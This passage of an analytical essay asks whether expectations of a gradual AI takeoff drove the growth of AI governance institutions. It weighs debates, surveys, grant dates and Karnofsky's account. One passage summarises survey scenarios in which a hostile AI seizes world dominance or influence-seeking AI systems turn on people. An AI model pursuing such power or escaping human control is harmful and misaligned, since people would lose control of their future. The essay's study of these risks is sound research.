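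Ngo's point also bears on what caused the growth. If a researcher took up AI governance in 2016 expecting a fast takeoff and was still working on it in 2020 but expecting a gradual one, the new belief cannot be why she started. It may be why she stayed, or it may only have changed which questions she worked on. Dafoe's 2020 essay fits this pattern, since he argued for preparing for several kinds of takeoff four years after planning the Yale group.

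In autumn 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano finally argued at length in writing. On 14 September, after a separate discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky commented on Christiano's essay as he read it. The transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), opens with his complaint that it was disingenuous to say slow takeoff means a larger impact sooner, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to come later, counting from 2021. Both men had a point. Christiano was counting back from superintelligence, and on that count weaker AI does change the world earlier in a slow takeoff. But a policymaker counting forward from today may find that people who expect a slow takeoff think she has more time.

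Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a prediction on which they disagreed, and one they found was whether an AI would be good enough to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at about 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores. Because Yudkowsky had thought this at least twice as likely as Christiano did, somebody who had trusted the two equally should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one on this evidence alone. That is a modest shift, and the forecasts were informal. The result also concerns how fast AI learns mathematics, which is a different question from whether one project could outpace the rest of the world.

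As of October 2026, AI systems do part of the work of AI research, so the feedback loop that Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about has begun in some form, though people still disagree about how much it will speed up progress. World output is growing far too slowly to double in four years, so some people who expect superintelligence soon conclude that takeoff will count as fast by Christiano's measure, even if AI itself has improved steadily.

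### What two surveys asked

Nobody surveyed the field about takeoff speed every year, but two surveys covered closely related questions. Grace, Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and two colleagues ran the first in 2016 and published it as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They wrote to all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied.

Survey respondents were asked to assume that machines would at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to estimate what would happen within two years of that point. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would by then be vastly better than people at all tasks. The median estimate for an explosive rise in the pace of technological progress in the same period was 20%.

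Another question described the intelligence explosion directly. AI systems would do nearly all research and development, and within five years the feedback would make technological progress more than ten times faster. Respondents rated how likely this argument was to be broadly correct:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Quite likely | 12% |
| Likely | 17% |
| About even | 21% |
| Unlikely | 24% |
| Quite unlikely | 26% |

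Half of the machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016 leaned against the argument for fast takeoff, and 29% leaned towards it. They were therefore more sceptical of fast takeoff than the people Grace described in 2018. Very few of them founded governance institutes, though, so scepticism about fast takeoff was probably not enough on its own to make people work on governance.

The survey's questions about takeoff speed covered only the period after machines had overtaken people, while Christiano's claim is mostly about the years before that. The survey's forecasts for particular jobs are more relevant to his claim. According to *Katja Grace on why expert opinion isn't a great guide* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), the researchers expected AI to outdo people at driving trucks by 2027, at retail work by 2031, at writing bestsellers by 2049 and at surgery by 2053. This 26-year spread suggests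 a gradual change, although nobody asked respondents to describe one. Grace treated such forecasts as weak evidence.

Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett ran the second survey, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, in August 2020 and published it in 2021. They wrote to 135 researchers at the main AI safety and governance organisations, including the Future of Humanity Institute, CSET and Open Philanthropy, and 75 (56%) replied. The sample was much better for this question because it included people who had joined as the field grew.

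Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent loss, and estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. In one scenario, taken from *Superintelligence*, a single hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world. Two others were based on an essay by Christiano. In the first, many AI systems pursue badly chosen goals until people lose control of the future. In the second, AI systems that seek influence eventually turn on people. The rest covered war, deliberate misuse and anything else.

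The respondents disagreed widely about which scenario was most likely, and most said they were very unsure of their answers. The field was therefore divided in 2020, when GovAI and CSET were both well established. If it had grown because its members expected a gradual takeoff, the respondents would probably have leaned more clearly toward the scenarios without a sudden winner.

That inference is weak because the survey had no question about takeoff speed. An influence-seeking AI could turn on people after either a fast or a gradual takeoff, and a government could misuse AI after either. Respondents were also not asked when they had joined the field, what they had believed then, or whether their beliefs about speed had affected their choice of work. The two surveys cannot show a change over time, because they had different respondents and different questions.

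### The dates side by side

| Date | Opinion on takeoff speed | Institutions and grants |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Hanson and Yudkowsky debate takeoff | |
| 2014 | Bostrom thinks fast or moderate takeoff more likely than slow | |
| July 2015 | | Grant for the Oxford-Cambridge centre |
| 2016 | Grace and colleagues survey machine-learning researchers | Dafoe and Flynn's group at Yale; Open Philanthropy's first grant mainly for governance |
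| 2017 | | Governance of AI Program at Oxford; grants to OpenAI, UCLA and Yale |
| February 2018 | AI Impacts and Christiano argue against a sudden takeoff | |
| Later in 2018 | Garfinkel's London talk | Wilson Center seminars; second grant for Danzig's work |
| January 2019 | Ngo lists six arguments | First CSET grant |
| 2020 | Clarke and colleagues' respondents disagree; essays by Garfinkel and Dafoe | Fourteen grants mainly for governance |
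| 2021 | Yudkowsky and Christiano debate | GovAI leaves Oxford; two more grants to CSET |

Every step in GovAI's formation up to the Oxford programme came before the arguments of February 2018. Four of the 22 grants that Muehlhauser judged to be more than 90% for governance were made before 2018. Those four account for about 4% of the money in the 22 grants, or about a third if CSET is left out. Adding the governance share of the 2017 OpenAI grant raises the pre-2018 portion to between a fifth and a third of the new total, including CSET, depending on which figure in Muehlhauser's range is used.

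Funders committed most of the money after Christiano's essay, which seems to support the gradual-takeoff explanation better than the founding dates do. But nearly all of that money was the CSET grant, which also came shortly after the creation of the American commission on AI and the release of China's national plan.

The essay also had little time to influence the foundation's decision to back CSET. The case for CSET drew on Danzig's work, which the foundation was already funding in 2017. For the essay to have been decisive, the foundation's staff would have had to read it, change their minds, decide that governments mattered more, and settle on a new think tank, all in less than a year. That is possible, especially for people who knew Christiano and could have heard his views earlier. The new arguments had more time to influence the two 2021 grants to CSET, but by then CSET's own record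 could justify them.

### Did private opinion shift earlier?

A defender of the gradual-takeoff explanation can reply that publication dates are a poor guide to when beliefs changed. Researchers talk for years before they write anything down, as Grace said of this debate. Christiano was advising Open Philanthropy by 2017. If the foundation's leaders had privately concluded by 2015 or 2016 that takeoff would be gradual, a 2018 essay would show only when the view became public.

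The best evidence about those private views is an account Karnofsky wrote at the time. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) summarises how he went from a sceptic of work on AI risk to an advocate, a change he called "a major factor" in the foundation's taking up that work. The longer version, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, starts in 2007, when people around Yudkowsky's institute first told him about the risks.

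He had found the idea intriguing but held back because no recognised experts endorsed it, and he assumed that they had good counterarguments they were not bothering to write down. By 2012 he thought he knew the main one. The institute imagined advanced AI as an agent that pursues goals, whereas he thought it could be a tool that answers questions and leaves decisions to people.

Karnofsky then gradually lost confidence in the silent experts. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met people who worked in machine learning and found that most of their colleagues had no particular rebuttal and were not interested. In January 2014 the foundation began looking into the subject. The biggest change came when Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule it, but it got a great deal of favourable attention, and Stuart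 Russell agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem. The critics did not persuade Karnofsky, and none of them used his argument about tools.

A conference that the Future of Life Institute held in Puerto Rico in early 2015 convinced Holden Karnofsky that no existing field had the relevant expertise. He also came to think that the methods researchers were then excited about, especially reinforcement learning, might make agents easier to build than tools. During 2015 he changed his mind considerably about how soon transformative AI might arrive.

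Karnofsky does not mention takeoff speed among his reasons for changing his mind about AI. The closest he comes is a complaint that the institute's staff had seemed to think they might build general AI themselves, well ahead of everyone else. He took this as one sign that they had an unrealistic view of their own abilities. Someone who expected a sudden takeoff could share this doubt about one small group.

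Karnofsky's explanation of why transformative AI might come soon points, if anything, the other way, because he allowed that a few more general breakthroughs might be enough. He relied on long discussions with three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who were listing the core problems that AI had yet to solve. It was not clear to them that the list was long, and many of the problems looked as if they might share solutions. Karnofsky called this possible but far from certain. If it was right, progress could be abrupt.

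The foundation also tried not to depend on any forecast of this kind, and Karnofsky made it a principle to support work that would be useful in many scenarios. Daniel Dewey, whom the foundation had paid to map the field in 2015, gave a reason for governance work that fits this principle. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, he said that effective altruists had paid less attention to strategic risks, meaning the harm that governments and other powerful actors might do in reacting to the prospect of transformative AI. Those reactions could come years before any takeoff began.

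Karnofsky's account of his change of mind is imperfect evidence, because people misremember what persuaded them and he was writing for the public as the head of a foundation. But he had little reason to hide a belief in gradual takeoff, which would have sounded more moderate than the views he did admit to. He also admitted less flattering things, such as having housemates with ties to the effective altruism community. His silence about takeoff speed is therefore fairly strong evidence that it did not decide the matter for him by September 2016. It does not show what he came to think over the next two years, when the foundation paid for CSET, or what Dafoe, Flynn and Bostrom privately thought.

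### Evidence that would settle it

The foundation's internal grant memos would be the most direct test of the gradual-takeoff explanation. CSET's staff reviewed the published case for their grant, but the foundation's staff presumably wrote a franker one before they approved the money. A 2018 memo that argued for working with governments because takeoff would probably take years would strongly support the explanation. If the staff discussed takeoff speed and recommended the grant regardless of it, the explanation would fail for CSET, and therefore for most of the money before 2021.

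Dated interviews and talks are easier to get. Open Philanthropy (2017) published a transcript of Karnofsky speaking to donors in New York that May and another from December. 80,000 Hours (2018) interviewed him in February 2018, the month of Christiano's essay. Comparing his remarks across those ten months with what he said in 2019 and 2020 could show when, if ever, he started to give gradual takeoff as a reason for governance work. The same could be done for Dafoe, who has given many talks. The drawback of public remarks is that speakers choose their reasons to suit the audience.

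A survey of governance researchers could reach people who never gave interviews and ask when they joined, what they then believed about takeoff speed, and whether they would have chosen differently had they believed the opposite. It would also need to survey technical safety researchers for comparison. Suppose that 30% of the people who entered governance in 2015 to 2017 expected a gradual takeoff, and 60% of those who entered in 2019 to 2021. If the share among technical safety researchers also rose from 30% to 60%, the belief had spread in both fields and was not steering people towards governance. If the technical share rose only to 35%, the governance share would have risen by 25 points more, and a good candidate explanation would be that belief in gradual takeoff drew people into governance.

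Such a survey would rely on memory, and people who now expect a gradual takeoff will tend to recall having always expected one. Applications written at the time would be better evidence. If the forms for GovAI's 2019 fellowship asked people why they wanted to work on AI governance, and GovAI kept them, the answers would show the reasons applicants gave then.
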